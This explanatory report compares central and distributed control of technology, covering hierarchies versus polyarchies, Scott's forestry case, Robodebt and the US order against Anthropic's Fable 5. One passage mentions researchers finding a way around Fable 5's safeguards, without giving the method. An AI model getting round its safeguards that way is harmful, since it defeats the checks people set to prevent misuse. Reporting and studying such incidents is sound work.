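# Central and Distributed Control of Powerful Technology: Which Makes Harmful Errors More Likely?

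## What do central and distributed control mean?

Under central control, one authority, such as a ministry, a regulator or a single company, makes decisions about a technology for everyone. Under distributed control, many people or organisations decide for themselves. Most real arrangements fall somewhere between the two. People have long argued over their merits, and the economist Raaj Sah traces the political version of the argument to Plato's ranking of governments (Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*). This report covers the part of the argument that concerns mistakes. People misjudge technologies under any arrangement, but the arrangement affects how often people act on a misjudgement, how many suffer from it, and how soon someone corrects it.

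Writers see dangers in both central and distributed control. Critics of top-down control argue that it multiplies the effect of a planner's overconfidence, because one judgement then applies to everybody. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power around artificial intelligence (AI), warns that too much distribution can start a race to the bottom and that too much centralisation creates single points of failure.

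Much of the current dispute is about AI, and three terms come up often. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable yet developed. Model weights are the numerical settings a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, sometimes for days.

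### Four layers of control

Four powers over a technology can each sit with one party or with many:

- the power to develop it
- the power to decide whether to use it
- the power to stop it
- the power over the infrastructure it runs on, such as data centres and networks

Claude Fable 5, a frontier model that the American company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, shows how much these can differ. One company developed it, but customers chose whether to use it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the company's description of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic was protesting against a government order at the time, and the model was three days old, so the figure is probably a better guide to how many people could use Fable 5 than to how many had. The model ran on Anthropic's own platform and on the clouds of Amazon, Google and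 Microsoft.

The US government held part of the power to stop Fable 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department, citing national security, barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The order did not formally restrict American customers, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June but kept the option of reimposing them, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". Fable 5 therefore had one developer, a handful of hosts, very many independent users, and a government outside all three groups that could halt it.

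The layers are separable, but they constrain one another. When the company Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion, anyone who accepted the terms of use could download it, modify it and run it on their own computer, as Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) describe in *Democratising AI*. Once copies sit on private machines, no one can switch them all off, so the power to stop the technology is largely distributed along with the infrastructure. However, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that running a downloadable model at large scale still takes specialised chips, which usually sit in big data centres and cost more than most people can afford. A government can intervene at those data centres, so some central power to stop the technology remains.

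Distributed control also differs from democratic control. Seger and colleagues distinguish four things AI companies mean when they promise to democratise AI: spreading its use, development, profits, or governance. These goals can conflict. If the public has a say over AI and prefers to restrict access to some systems, democratic governance produces central control over their use.

### Decentralised and distributed networks

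Engineers draw a further distinction within the infrastructure layer, and their terms cause much confusion. The terms go back to Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. His *On Distributed Communications* (1964) compared network designs by how well they would survive an enemy attack on their stations and links.

*Decentralisation* (Bodó, Brekke and Hoepman, 2021) describes the three network shapes that engineers took from this work. A centralised network is a star in which every station connects only to one hub, so losing the hub cuts every station off. A decentralised network is a hierarchy of stars, with local hubs connected to higher hubs. If a few hubs are lost, the network splits into islands, and stations can reach only others on their own island. A distributed network is a mesh in which every station has roughly the same number of links. If it loses a few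 stations, even ones chosen to do the most damage, the rest can still reach one another, though perhaps by a longer route. By this classification the internet is decentralised but not distributed, which is one technical explanation of why governments and large companies have more control over it than its pioneers expected.

People who train AI models use the words "distributed" and "decentralised" differently. For Kryś and colleagues, distributed training takes place at several distant sites under one coordinator, while decentralised training uses computers contributed by a community and has no central coordinator. They classify examples by the number of parties and sites involved. xAI trained Grok 3 at one site, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across many. INTELLECT-1, which volunteers trained over the internet, involved many parties and many sites. A company that spreads its training over five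 data centres therefore still has central control of it.

Spreading out a network's machines may not spread out power, even when that is the aim. Bodó and colleagues observe that the rules of distributed networks need maintenance and occasional revision, and that the people who do this work often form a closed or hierarchical group. Bitcoin miners with cheaper electricity gain an advantage over other miners. The shape of a network is fairly weak evidence of who controls it, so the terms in the next part concern who makes the decisions, regardless of the network's shape.

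### Mandate, veto and adoption

Under a central mandate, one authority decides that a technology will be used, and everyone under that authority must use it or submit to it. Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example. According to the record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services set out from 2015 to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare, and it relied heavily on income averaging. This meant taking a person's annual income from tax data and spreading it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then drew benefits while unemployed for the other six. Averaging would give them A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those in which they had truthfully reported no income, and the mismatch would look like a debt. Recipients could not opt out. One critic of the scheme told LSJ,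 an Australian legal magazine, that recipients also had to prove, in effect, that they owed nothing.

Under a central veto, one authority can forbid or withhold a technology but does not make anyone use it. In drug licensing, for example, a company may not sell a new medicine until the regulator has accepted the evidence on its safety and efficacy, but the licence does not oblige doctors to prescribe the medicine or patients to take it. The order against Fable 5 was also a veto, but it came after release. Vetoes can also be informal. Sobhan reports that OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request.

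Distributed adoption means that many people or organisations each decide whether and how to use a technology. A downloadable model such as Stable Diffusion is a close example, because people can use it without the developer's approval and the developer would struggle to stop them.

Mandates and vetoes should be distinguished, though people often group them together as "government control", because they can fail in different ways. An authority with a mandate can force a harmful technology on people who would have refused it. An authority with only a veto cannot do this, because even if it wrongly approves a technology, other people must still choose to use it before anyone is harmed, and some of them may be more careful than the regulator. It can, however, deprive everyone of a good technology by blocking it.

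### Two kinds of error

An error of commission is going ahead with something harmful. An error of omission is blocking or missing something beneficial. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), an economics paper on how organisations choose projects, calls approving a bad project a Type-II error and rejecting a good one a Type-I error. It also describes the basic trade-off between them. If a committee of fixed size requires more of its members to agree before it accepts a project, it will accept fewer bad projects but reject more good ones.

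Fable 5 is a small-scale example. The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company also acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The change reduced errors of commission but increased errors of omission. Whether it was worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is, so counting errors is not enough to judge it.

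Errors of omission are also harder to see. People who received a false debt notice knew about it and could complain, but most people who would have benefited from a medicine that a regulator never licensed don't know that they were affected. Any historical comparison of central and distributed control is therefore likely to undercount omissions, which makes whichever arrangement blocks more look better than it is.

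### Four measures of harm

"More harmful errors" can mean at least four things: errors happen more often, each one does more damage, they happen at the same time, or they are harder to reverse. An arrangement can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

An example shows how the first two differ. Suppose a country has ten provinces, and any decision-maker has a 10% chance of wrongly adopting a certain new system. If a national ministry decides for the whole country, there is a 10% chance that all ten provinces are harmed. If each province decides independently, the chance that at least one is harmed is about 65%, but the chance that all ten are is one in ten billion. The expected number of provinces harmed is one in both cases. Which arrangement a reader prefers will therefore depend on whether they care more about how often errors happen, which favors the ministry, or about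 avoiding a national disaster, which favors the provinces.

Sah makes the general version of this point with an analogy to investment. If a sum is divided among many managers, drawn at random from the same pool and acting independently, the average result is the same as with one manager, but results vary less. He claims that, other things equal, centralised societies will be more volatile than decentralised ones, though not that the two perform equally well on average in practice. The size of a harm also depends on where people use the technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the likelihood and severity of losing control over AI systems depend heavily on the setting, and that critical settings include energy grids and financial systems.

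The provincial example assumes that the provinces make mistakes independently. Baran (1962), in *On Distributed Communications Networks*, noted that the same condition applies in engineering, where each spare part brings an exponential gain in reliability only if the parts fail for unrelated reasons. Three backups that each fail one time in ten will all fail one time in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if a single cause brings down all three. Ten provinces that follow the same consultant or buy from the same supplier are therefore not ten independent decision-makers. The example also assumes that each province suffers only from its own mistakes. If one province's error could harm the whole country, the relevant risk would be the 65%.

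The remaining measure is how easily an error can be reversed. This often matters most, since a large error that lasts a week may do less damage than a modest one that lasts for years. Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government continued it until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days. Two cases are too few to conclude that vetoes are easier to undo than mandates, especially since Anthropic had lawyers, engineers and direct access to officials, which welfare recipients largely lacked. Reversal is also difficult under distributed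 adoption, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of strangers have copied.

Sah connects the size of an error with how hard it is to reverse. If an economy performs far worse once its accumulated capital falls below some threshold, one very bad ruler can push capital below that threshold within a few years, and competent successors will then struggle for a long time.

### Error and abuse of power

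An error is a misjudgement by someone who is trying to do the job. Abuse of power is the use of control for ends outside the job, such as punishing a critic or keeping office. Many objections to central control are about abuse, but outsiders can find it hard to tell abuse from error, as with the Fable 5 order. Officials told Anthropic that they had acted after learning of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, and said that the technique was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. Kahn reports that some observers saw the order as a further attempt to punish a company already in dispute with the Pentagon, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its models were. Dean Ball, a former policy adviser to the same administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic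 or extreme caution about national security.

The motives of those in control often make little difference to how frequent or large their mistakes are. Abuse matters here mainly when it prevents mistakes from being corrected. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI systems in authoritarian uses, argues that centralised systems leave fewer institutions able to veto or constrain them, so whoever runs one can more easily capture its oversight. One of its cases is Sfera, a Russian surveillance system exempt from any legal oversight of biometric technology. Operators of such a system may at first make no more mistakes than anyone else, but outsiders have no standing to point the mistakes out, and an official who would lose face by admitting one can hide it.

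"Is central control safer?" is therefore too vague a question to answer. It needs to specify what is being controlled (development, use, the power to stop, or infrastructure), what the alternative is, and which kind of error is at issue. For example, would a government veto over the release of frontier model weights, compared with leaving the decision to each developer, make errors of commission rarer, smaller, less likely to occur together or easier to reverse, and how many errors of omission would it add? Central control could easily be safer in the form of that veto but not in the form of a mandate that every public agency use the same model.

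## Why might imposing a technology from above magnify mistakes?

Anyone who makes plans is prone to overconfidence, in business and farming as much as in government. The case against mandates is that they do more damage with the same amount of it, both because one judgement applies to everybody and because the usual ways of noticing and undoing a mistake stop working. "Hubris multiplier" is a handy name for this. The phrase has no established author, but most parts of the argument do. In its strongest form it is a chain:

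1. A planner relies on a simplified picture of the world and overrates it.
2. Authority applies the plan everywhere.
3. The plan shuts out what local people know.
4. Bad news does not reach the planner, or the planner ignores it.
5. The people affected cannot leave.
6. Sunk costs delay reversal.

Planners are more likely to make a bad decision when they overrate a simplified picture and ignore local knowledge. Applying the decision everywhere increases the damage, and the rest of the chain makes it last longer. A mandate can have some of these features without the others, so it matters what each one adds to the harm and what would prevent it.

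### The simplified forest

The political scientist James C. Scott begins *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with the forests of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials there wanted a steady income from timber and feared that wood was running short. Traditionally, they divided a forest into as many equal plots as a tree takes years to grow and cut one plot a year, but the plots held very different amounts of good timber, so the income was erratic. Around 1765, foresters began measuring the wood itself. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk side by side through a sample plot and tag every tree with a nail, using five colours for five sizes of tree. He then counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size the plot held. Mathematicians calculated the saleable wood in a standard tree of each size and drew up tables that let officials estimate the yield of a whole forest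 without seeing it.

Scott calls this making the forest legible, or easy for someone at the centre to count, compare and manage. Permanent surnames, land registers and standard weights did the same for people and property. He regards such simplifications as ordinary tools of government, necessary for public welfare but also useful to despots. The foresters' tables left out undergrowth, insects and birds, and the grazing, food and medicines that peasants took from the woods, but none of these was needed to estimate timber.

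The trouble began when foresters remade the forests to match the tables, clearing the undergrowth and planting straight rows of trees of one species and one age, most often Norway spruce. The first crop did so well that the method spread around the world. But a crop could take eighty years to mature, and the second one grew much less well. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first spruces had apparently lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up, and clearing the dead wood and undergrowth had disrupted the soil's renewal. Storms could also flatten trees of the same age more easily, and pests that specialised in spruce multiplied.

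A landowner who overrated spruce could have ruined one estate. Foresters with authority behind them made the same mistake on a larger scale, applying the new principles as strictly as they could to most large German forests. Imposing a method so widely also removes the comparison that would expose the mistake. If half of a country's forests stay mixed, anyone can see which half is doing better.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that someone who changes a whole society at once learns very little, even from failure, because they cannot tell which measure caused which result. He called this utopian social engineering, in which the engineer starts from a blueprint of the whole society. He contrasted it with piecemeal social engineering, in which the engineer changes one institution at a time, aims at the worst existing evils, and expects to make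 corrections.

Trials and staged introduction therefore break this link only if failures appear faster than the plan spreads. A trial planting of spruce in 1800 would have looked excellent until the 1880s, though it would still have left more of the old forest standing.

Simplification does harm only if the planner trusts it too much. Scott blames an ideology he calls high modernism, a supreme confidence that experts can use science to redesign nature and society. He insists that it was a faith that borrowed the prestige of science, and *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), a commentary on his book, reads him as an opponent of authoritarian rule, not of science. But overconfidence can also come from ordinary incentives. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a paper on American arms procurement, argues that forecasts are inflated both by rivalry between the armed services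 and by programme managers who misrepresent their projects to get money. In such a system, a forecast can win funding even if nobody believes it. The paper recommends independent reviews and phased investment, which should help whether or not the optimism is sincere.

### What the centre cannot know

Even a modest planner would lack information. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place. Besides scientific knowledge, people know about particular circumstances. For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Such facts cannot reach a central authority as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and a decision may depend on those details.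 Hayek concluded that planners have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

People on the spot also need to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek thought they could learn enough from prices. If a source of tin dries up, the price rises and tens of thousands of users economise, though hardly any of them know why. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, the economist Brad DeLong (1999) recounts the reply of Hayek's socialist opponents, who said planners could imitate a market and also correct for effects that markets ignore. DeLong, no follower of Hayek, says economists of his own persuasion accepted long ago that Hayek's side had won. That seems right for the planning of whole economies, but the opponents' reply still has some force for a technology that harms third parties, because the price its users pay doesn't include the harm.

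Scott extends Hayek's argument from facts to skills, using the Greek word *metis* for practical knowledge that people can gain only through experience. *Book Review and Analysis*, Zetland's 2025 review, quotes his example of a ship's captain who understands navigation in general but is less skilled than a local pilot in the pilot's own waters. Formal systems depend on metis more than their designers realise. In a work-to-rule strike, production nearly halts when employees follow every instruction to the letter, because the official rules never covered everything they did. DeLong complains that most of this is Hayek's argument and that Scott gives him too little credit. But Scott draws a different political conclusion, because he thinks large markets can flatten local knowledge as thoroughly as states can.

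Shutting out local knowledge makes a plan worse from the start, even if the planner is honest and clever. An authority can avoid this by setting the aim and letting people on the spot choose the means, or by letting them refuse. Local knowledge also matters less for some questions than for others. Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may command the best scientific knowledge, though somebody still has to choose the experts. Experts can largely settle whether a drug damages the liver, but whether a particular patient should take it depends much more on what the patient and the doctor know.

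### Why the mistakes last

Popper doubted that an authoritarian planner who starts out wrong would learn from complaints, because rebuilding a society inconveniences many people. The planner has to ignore many complaints, and in suppressing the unreasonable ones will suppress reasonable ones too. Subjects who fear punishment stop complaining, so even a benevolent ruler can no longer find out whether a policy works. The communist revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg made a similar case against Lenin. In passages that DeLong quotes from Scott's book, she argued that only experience can correct mistakes when people attempt something new, and that public life withers without elections and a free press.

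Elections and a free press are the usual remedy, but they work less well when the victims are few or unpopular. Scott cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that they prevent famines because newspapers report hunger and voters punish rulers for it, even though the rulers do not go hungry themselves. Australia had both, yet its government kept running the Robodebt scheme for about three years after the criticism became loud. Ministers and officials did not have to suppress the bad news because they could safely ignore it.

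Leaving is another check on mistakes, and it works even if nobody in charge is listening. From 1973 to 1976 the Tanzanian government tried to move the whole rural population into new villages, where it hoped to provide schools, clean water and tractors. Many of the five million farmers it moved ended up on poor soil, or too far from their fields to guard the crops. Some fled, and others smuggled goods or delayed complying. DeLong, following Scott, says this resistance and the weakness of the Tanzanian state were among the few things that limited the damage. People who leave escape the harm themselves, and they also make it harder for officials to report the village as a success. A mandate without a real right to opt out prevents both effects.

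Mistakes also become harder to reverse as a technology spreads. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described this problem as a dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This can happen without a mandate. Cars spread through millions of separate purchases, and it would now be very hard for cities to do without them. A mandate probably makes the dilemma worse, because everyone comes to depend on the technology sooner and with less evidence, and because the officials who ordered it have reputations to protect.

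In *The Management of Scale* (1992), Collingridge examined technologies that are inflexible by design, such as nuclear power. They come in large units, take a long time to build, need a lot of capital up front and depend on special infrastructure. If a power station takes ten years to build and a government wants twenty of them soon, the government must order most of them before it has learned anything from the first. Scott observes that projects on this scale usually need a public authority that can raise taxes, take land and move people, so inflexible technology tends to occur alongside central power.

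German foresters recognised the damage early but kept planting forests with a single species of conifer, which shows how people behave once they are committed to a method. In response to the damage, they invented what they called forest hygiene. They put up boxes for birds that had nested in hollow trees, raised ant colonies for schoolchildren to tend, and brought back several species of spider.

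Zetland lists the rules that Scott draws from such cases: take small steps, favour reversible ones, and plan on surprises and human inventiveness. Following these rules would keep imposition from above from magnifying mistakes, but some valuable things, such as a national electricity grid, are hard to build in small, reversible steps.

### Did Scott pick his failures?

The economist Paul Seabright, the best-known critic of Scott's book, reviewed it in the London Review of Books in 1999. He tells of a couple with no winemaking experience who bought a vineyard in the Languedoc in the early 1970s. They followed the advice of two professors exactly and produced wine that critics compared with the great growths of Bordeaux. Seabright says people expect the story to end badly because we like tales in which textbook knowledge fails, and he thinks Scott gave in to the same taste.

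The vineyard example counters the belief that book learning always loses to tradition, but it doesn't refute the hubris multiplier. The couple chose to trust the professors and risked their own money, while their neighbours could carry on as before, so only one vineyard would have failed if the professors had been wrong.

Seabright's complaint about the evidence is more serious. Scott studies how "certain schemes" have failed, as his subtitle says. Studying only failures can show what they had in common, but not whether successful schemes had it too. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* objects that Scott ignores the Green Revolution, in which high-yielding crops from the agronomist Norman Borlaug and others transformed harvests in poor countries. Seabright adds modern hygiene and public health, which he credits with almost all of the fall in infant mortality. He also objects that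 Scott's cases are too different to share a flaw, since they range from Soviet collectivisation, which killed millions of people, to modern scientific agriculture, which has fed millions.

Even the forest is a less clear failure than it looks. Seabright finds Scott "infuriatingly" coy about whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry. The loss of 20 to 30% is measured against the first crop of spruce, which was exceptionally good, so it does not show that the second crop yielded less timber than the old forest would have. Many of the old forests were already in poor condition. The loss also came after a long delay. An owner who discounts future income by only 2% a year values money due in eighty years at about a fifth of its amount, so the conversion may well have been a sound investment. But the peasants lost their grazing, food and raw materials at once, and they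 had no share in the timber income to make up for it. The foresters' error was therefore probably smaller than the parable suggests if we count only timber, but larger once we include everyone who used the forest.

Scott's defenders can reply that he never said all planning fails. He names four conditions that "are necessary for a full-fledged disaster": the administrative simplification of nature and society, a high-modernist ideology, an authoritarian state prepared to use its full power, and a civil society too weak to resist. (*High modernism and expert knowledge* quotes a later passage that lists three, because it merges the simplification with the ambition behind it.) He says high-modernist plans could spur reform in a liberal democracy, because planners had to negotiate with organised citizens. He also grants that everyone now alive has benefited from the schemes of nineteenth-century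 doctors and engineers, who were often right when their opponents were wrong.

This reply deals with most of the counter-examples. Governments heavily promoted the Green Revolution's new seeds, for example, but farmers could mostly decide whether to sow them. However, the reply also makes the claim much narrower than the book's tone suggests. Scott himself says that foresters could not police the woods and that people living nearby kept grazing animals and taking firewood, so his opening example seems not to meet his own conditions. A proper test would compare schemes that met all four conditions with schemes that met only some. Scott drafted a chapter on one of the most useful candidates, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a huge development project in a democracy, but cut it to save space.

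The four conditions are best understood as explaining the size of a disaster, and serious harm can still occur when one is missing. Robodebt did serious harm without a revolutionary ideology or a dictatorship to enforce it. Like Scott's cases, it imposed a crude simplification that nobody could decline. Scott's claim that all four conditions must be present is plausible for death tolls like those of collectivisation or China's Great Leap Forward, though his cases cannot prove it.

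### Companies and algorithms

Scott wrote that large firms, like states, impose standards and grids, but that for capitalists "simplification must pay". A firm that misreads its customers loses money and eventually stops. Seabright found the comparison unconvincing because global trade has given most people far more choice of goods, while shoppers in planned economies might not find even one kind of apple.

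Writers on technology have sided with Scott. Farrell (2024), in *High Modernism made our world*, likens the planners of the 1960s to Silicon Valley entrepreneurs who believed that algorithms would make the world more efficient and harmonious. He sees Facebook's attempt to build a connected world as closely resembling the failed planned cities. Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier, in the Belfer Center's *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, argue that software now does what Scott's officials did, but faster and everywhere. Facebook sorts its users into categories that it can sell to advertisers, and a restaurant in New York has named itself "Thai Food Near Me" to suit a search engine. They add that automated systems can make the world legible to a machine without making it legible to the person in charge. If so, a planner may put too much trust in a picture of the world that they cannot inspect.

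A company can therefore work from a simplified picture and apply it widely, but it usually can't confine people to it, because customers can leave and the company sees the loss in its accounts. A company resembles a state more when leaving is harder, for example when its service has no serious rival, and it resembles one most in how it directs its own staff. An employer that makes its staff work by an algorithm is imposing a full mandate, even if the staff can resign. Raghavan and Schneier mention Amazon drivers who hang smartphones in trees to trick the system that directs them, which resembles what Tanzanian farmers did. *How AI Fails Us*, which the economist Glen Weyl (2021) wrote with several others, warns that the prevailing vision of AI tends to concentrate decisions in an engineering elite. One group's misjudgement would then affect more people, though how far this amounted to a mandate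 would depend on whether people could decline the results.

AI might also weaken one link in this argument. Large language models are not sets of explicit rules, and Farrell asks whether machine learning could capture some of the unwritten knowledge that Hayek and Scott valued, but he leaves the question open. A model may well learn a great deal of craft from what people have written and done. It would be harder for it to learn what Hayek's shipper knows, such as that a half-empty steamer is leaving today, because someone has to report that fact and people often have reasons to keep such facts to themselves.

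### Which parts apply to vetoes

Much of the chain depends on compulsion, so it applies only to mandates. If a regulator wrongly licenses a medicine, patients can still act on local knowledge by stopping the medicine if it makes them ill. Different doctors will also try different treatments, so the results can still be compared. A veto also involves little sunk cost of the kind Collingridge described, because an authority that has forbidden something has built nothing. It can usually reverse the ban by signing an order, although an industry that never got started may take years to appear.

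Other parts of the argument also apply to vetoes, with the error reversed. A regulator can put too much trust in a simplified picture of a danger as easily as a planner can in one of a benefit, and a ban applies that judgement to everyone, including people whose circumstances would have made the technology worth the risk. A mistaken veto may be harder to notice than a mistaken mandate, because the lost benefits never appear. Foresters eventually saw their spruces failing, but regulators can see what a banned technology would have achieved only if another country allowed it. Collingridge's dilemma also applies, because a veto is easiest to impose early, when the regulator knows least about the technology.

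The hubris multiplier is therefore a strong argument against forcing people to use a technology that nobody has tried for long, but a much weaker argument against letting an authority withhold it. The argument is just as strong, however, when an authority forbids every option but one, because people who need that kind of technology are then forced to use the approved one.

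## Which structure lets more errors through in theory?

The number of mistakes that get through depends on who needs whose approval, even if everyone is honest and equally fallible and there is no overconfident planner to start the hubris multiplier. Formal models can isolate this effect because they hold people's ability constant and change only how their decisions combine.

### One approval or two

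Sah and another economist, Joseph Stiglitz, compare two ways for fallible evaluators to choose projects in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; final version 1986). In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from a lower bureau and then from a higher one. In a polyarchy, two firms decide independently, so if one rejects a project, the other can still accept it.

Suppose each evaluator approves a certain project with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. A hierarchy accepts the project only if both evaluators approve it, which has probability p². A polyarchy rejects it only if both evaluators reject it, so it accepts the project with probability 1 − (1 − p)². Unless p is 0 or 1, the second probability is higher, so a polyarchy accepts more good projects than a hierarchy does, and also more bad ones.

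Suppose each evaluator approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. The last two columns give the net result of examining 100 good and 100 bad projects, counting each accepted bad project as a loss of 1.

| Structure | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Net result if a good project gains 1 | Net result if a good project gains 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 80% | 30% | 50 | 130 |
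| Hierarchy of two | 64% | 9% | 55 | 119 |
| Polyarchy of two | 96% | 51% | 45 | 141 |

The hierarchy does best when gains and losses are the same size, and the polyarchy does best when a good project gains twice what a bad one loses. As Sah and Stiglitz explain in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, both structures accept a project that both evaluators like and reject one that neither likes, but a polyarchy accepts a project that only one evaluator likes, while a hierarchy rejects it. The better structure therefore depends on whether projects that divide the evaluators are worth accepting on average. In the illustration, 32% of good projects and 42% of bad ones divide the evaluators, so when gains and losses are equal, it is better to reject these projects.

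In general, a polyarchy does better when

α x₁ p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − α) x₂ p₂(1 − p₂)

where α is the share of projects that are good, x₁ is the gain from a good project, x₂ is the loss from a bad one, and p₁ and p₂ are an evaluator's chances of approving each. With the probabilities above and equal numbers of good and bad projects, a good project has to gain about 1.3 times what a bad one loses before the polyarchy comes out ahead. An earlier version of the model, which Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, circulated as a working paper, gives a simple rule for equal stakes and equal numbers: a polyarchy does better if p₁ + p₂ is less than 1. In other words, second chances are valuable if evaluators are more likely to reject something good than to accept something bad, and second checks are valuable if the opposite is true.

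The formula can favour either structure for new technologies. Sah thinks that evaluators are especially likely to reject good ideas that are unfamiliar. When photocopying became feasible, Xerox saw an attractive market in it, but almost all the other big office-equipment companies did not. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's famous paper on pricing options, though one of them later accepted it. If there had been only one company or one journal, a single mistaken rejection might have been final. Such cases favour a polyarchy as long as the worst outcome is a wasted investment, but the formula favours a hierarchy if a bad project could start an epidemic, because x₂ is then enormous.

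### What the basic model leaves out

The evaluators in the table are equally strict in both structures, but real ones would probably adjust their standards. A firm in a polyarchy knows that nobody will check its decision and that the other firm has already rejected some of the projects it sees. Sah and Stiglitz show that profit-maximising firms will therefore set a higher standard than the bureaus of a hierarchy, which can partly rely on each other.

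Adjustable standards can even reverse the ranking. With fixed standards, a worse mix of projects favours the hierarchy. In one example with adjustable standards, Sah and Stiglitz find that the polyarchy earns more whenever fewer than half of the projects are good, which they consider the more realistic case. But the example assumes that errors of judgement never exceed a certain size. A firm can then set a standard that no bad project will meet, and the polyarchy gets two chances to find each good project without risking a bad one. Real evaluators can rarely set such a standard. The firms also have a reason to be strict only because they bear the losses from their own mistakes. If the harm falls on strangers, the table's figure of 51% may be closer to the truth.

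More evaluators make both structures more extreme. With ten evaluators of the same quality, a hierarchy would accept only 11% of good projects, and a polyarchy would accept 97% of bad ones. Combining the two works better. Suppose two firms each need two internal approvals, but either firm can go ahead alone. They would accept 87% of good projects and 17% of bad ones, which beats a single evaluator on both counts. Sah and Stiglitz show that adding enough such layers would bring errors as close to zero as one likes, and that only the cost of all the reviews prevents it. (Committees are another way to combine judgements, and their voting rules can set the bar anywhere between one approval and unanimity.)

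A central veto also fits into this model, as a regulator who must approve a project before the two independent firms can consider it. If the regulator is as fallible as each firm, the share of bad projects that get through falls from 51% to 15%, and the share of good ones from 96% to 77%. However, the firms may be less careful if they know a regulator has already checked a project, just as the bureaus in a hierarchy relax, and the reduction in bad projects would then be smaller.

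Sah and Stiglitz argue that a central authority will behave like a polyarchy only if it firmly commits to staying out. They are answering the objection that a central authority should never do worse than a polyarchy, since it can always choose to decentralise. They reply that an authority with the right to intervene also has a duty to intervene when something goes wrong, and has to collect information to do so. Their argument seems right, and governments find it hard to commit to staying out because voters blame them for failures they could have prevented.

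### Choosing the people in charge

The same approach applies to the choice of decision-makers. Suppose an organisation has two managers. It is more centralised if the senior one picks both successors than if each picks their own. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, find that the quality of managers varies more over time in the centralised case, because a manager with wide powers of appointment does a lot of good or a lot of damage, depending on how good they are.

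Suppose good managers choose a good successor 80% of the time and bad managers do so 40% of the time. In the long run, two-thirds of managers are good under either system. But both managers are bad 15% of the time if the senior one makes all the appointments, compared with 11% if each makes one. Both are also good more often, 48% of the time compared with 44%. This extra variation is harmful if a good manager can partly make up for a bad colleague, because the harm from a second bad manager is then greater than the benefit from a second good one.

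Sah uses similar reasoning to claim that centralised societies are more volatile. Defenders of centralisation can reply that a society that gives a few people great power will choose them more carefully. Imperial China selected its officials through elaborate examinations, and Britain selected its colonial administrators rigorously. Sah accepts that this is much better than nepotism. But candidates learn to pass the test, and nobody can foresee which qualities a society will need in twenty years. A larger group of decision-makers is more likely to include some people with those qualities.

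Sah also thinks the record of developing countries fits his argument. Most had highly centralised governments in the four decades before he wrote, and most performed poorly, although observers often credit strong central authority for rapid growth in places such as South Korea and Singapore. This generally poor performance is good evidence against the claim that centralisation causes growth, but weaker evidence that fallible leaders cause the volatility. Veetil (2017), in *Coordination in centralized and decentralized systems*, cites studies that find more variable economic performance in autocracies. He also cites a rival explanation from the economist Dani Rodrik, who argues that democracies are better at settling the internal conflicts that follow an outside shock.

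### One choice for twenty regions

The hierarchy and the polyarchy determine whether a project goes ahead, and a mandate also determines how many people the project reaches. A larger version of the earlier ten-province example shows when this matters. Suppose a technology would be harmful in all of twenty regions, and whoever decides again has a 10% chance of wrongly adopting it. These numbers are illustrative.

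| | One central choice | Twenty independent choices |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of regions that adopt | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that all twenty adopt | 10% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Chance that at least one adopts | 10% | 88% |
| Expected number harmed if harm stays in the adopting region | 2 | 2 |
| Expected number harmed if one adoption harms everyone | 2 | 17.6 |

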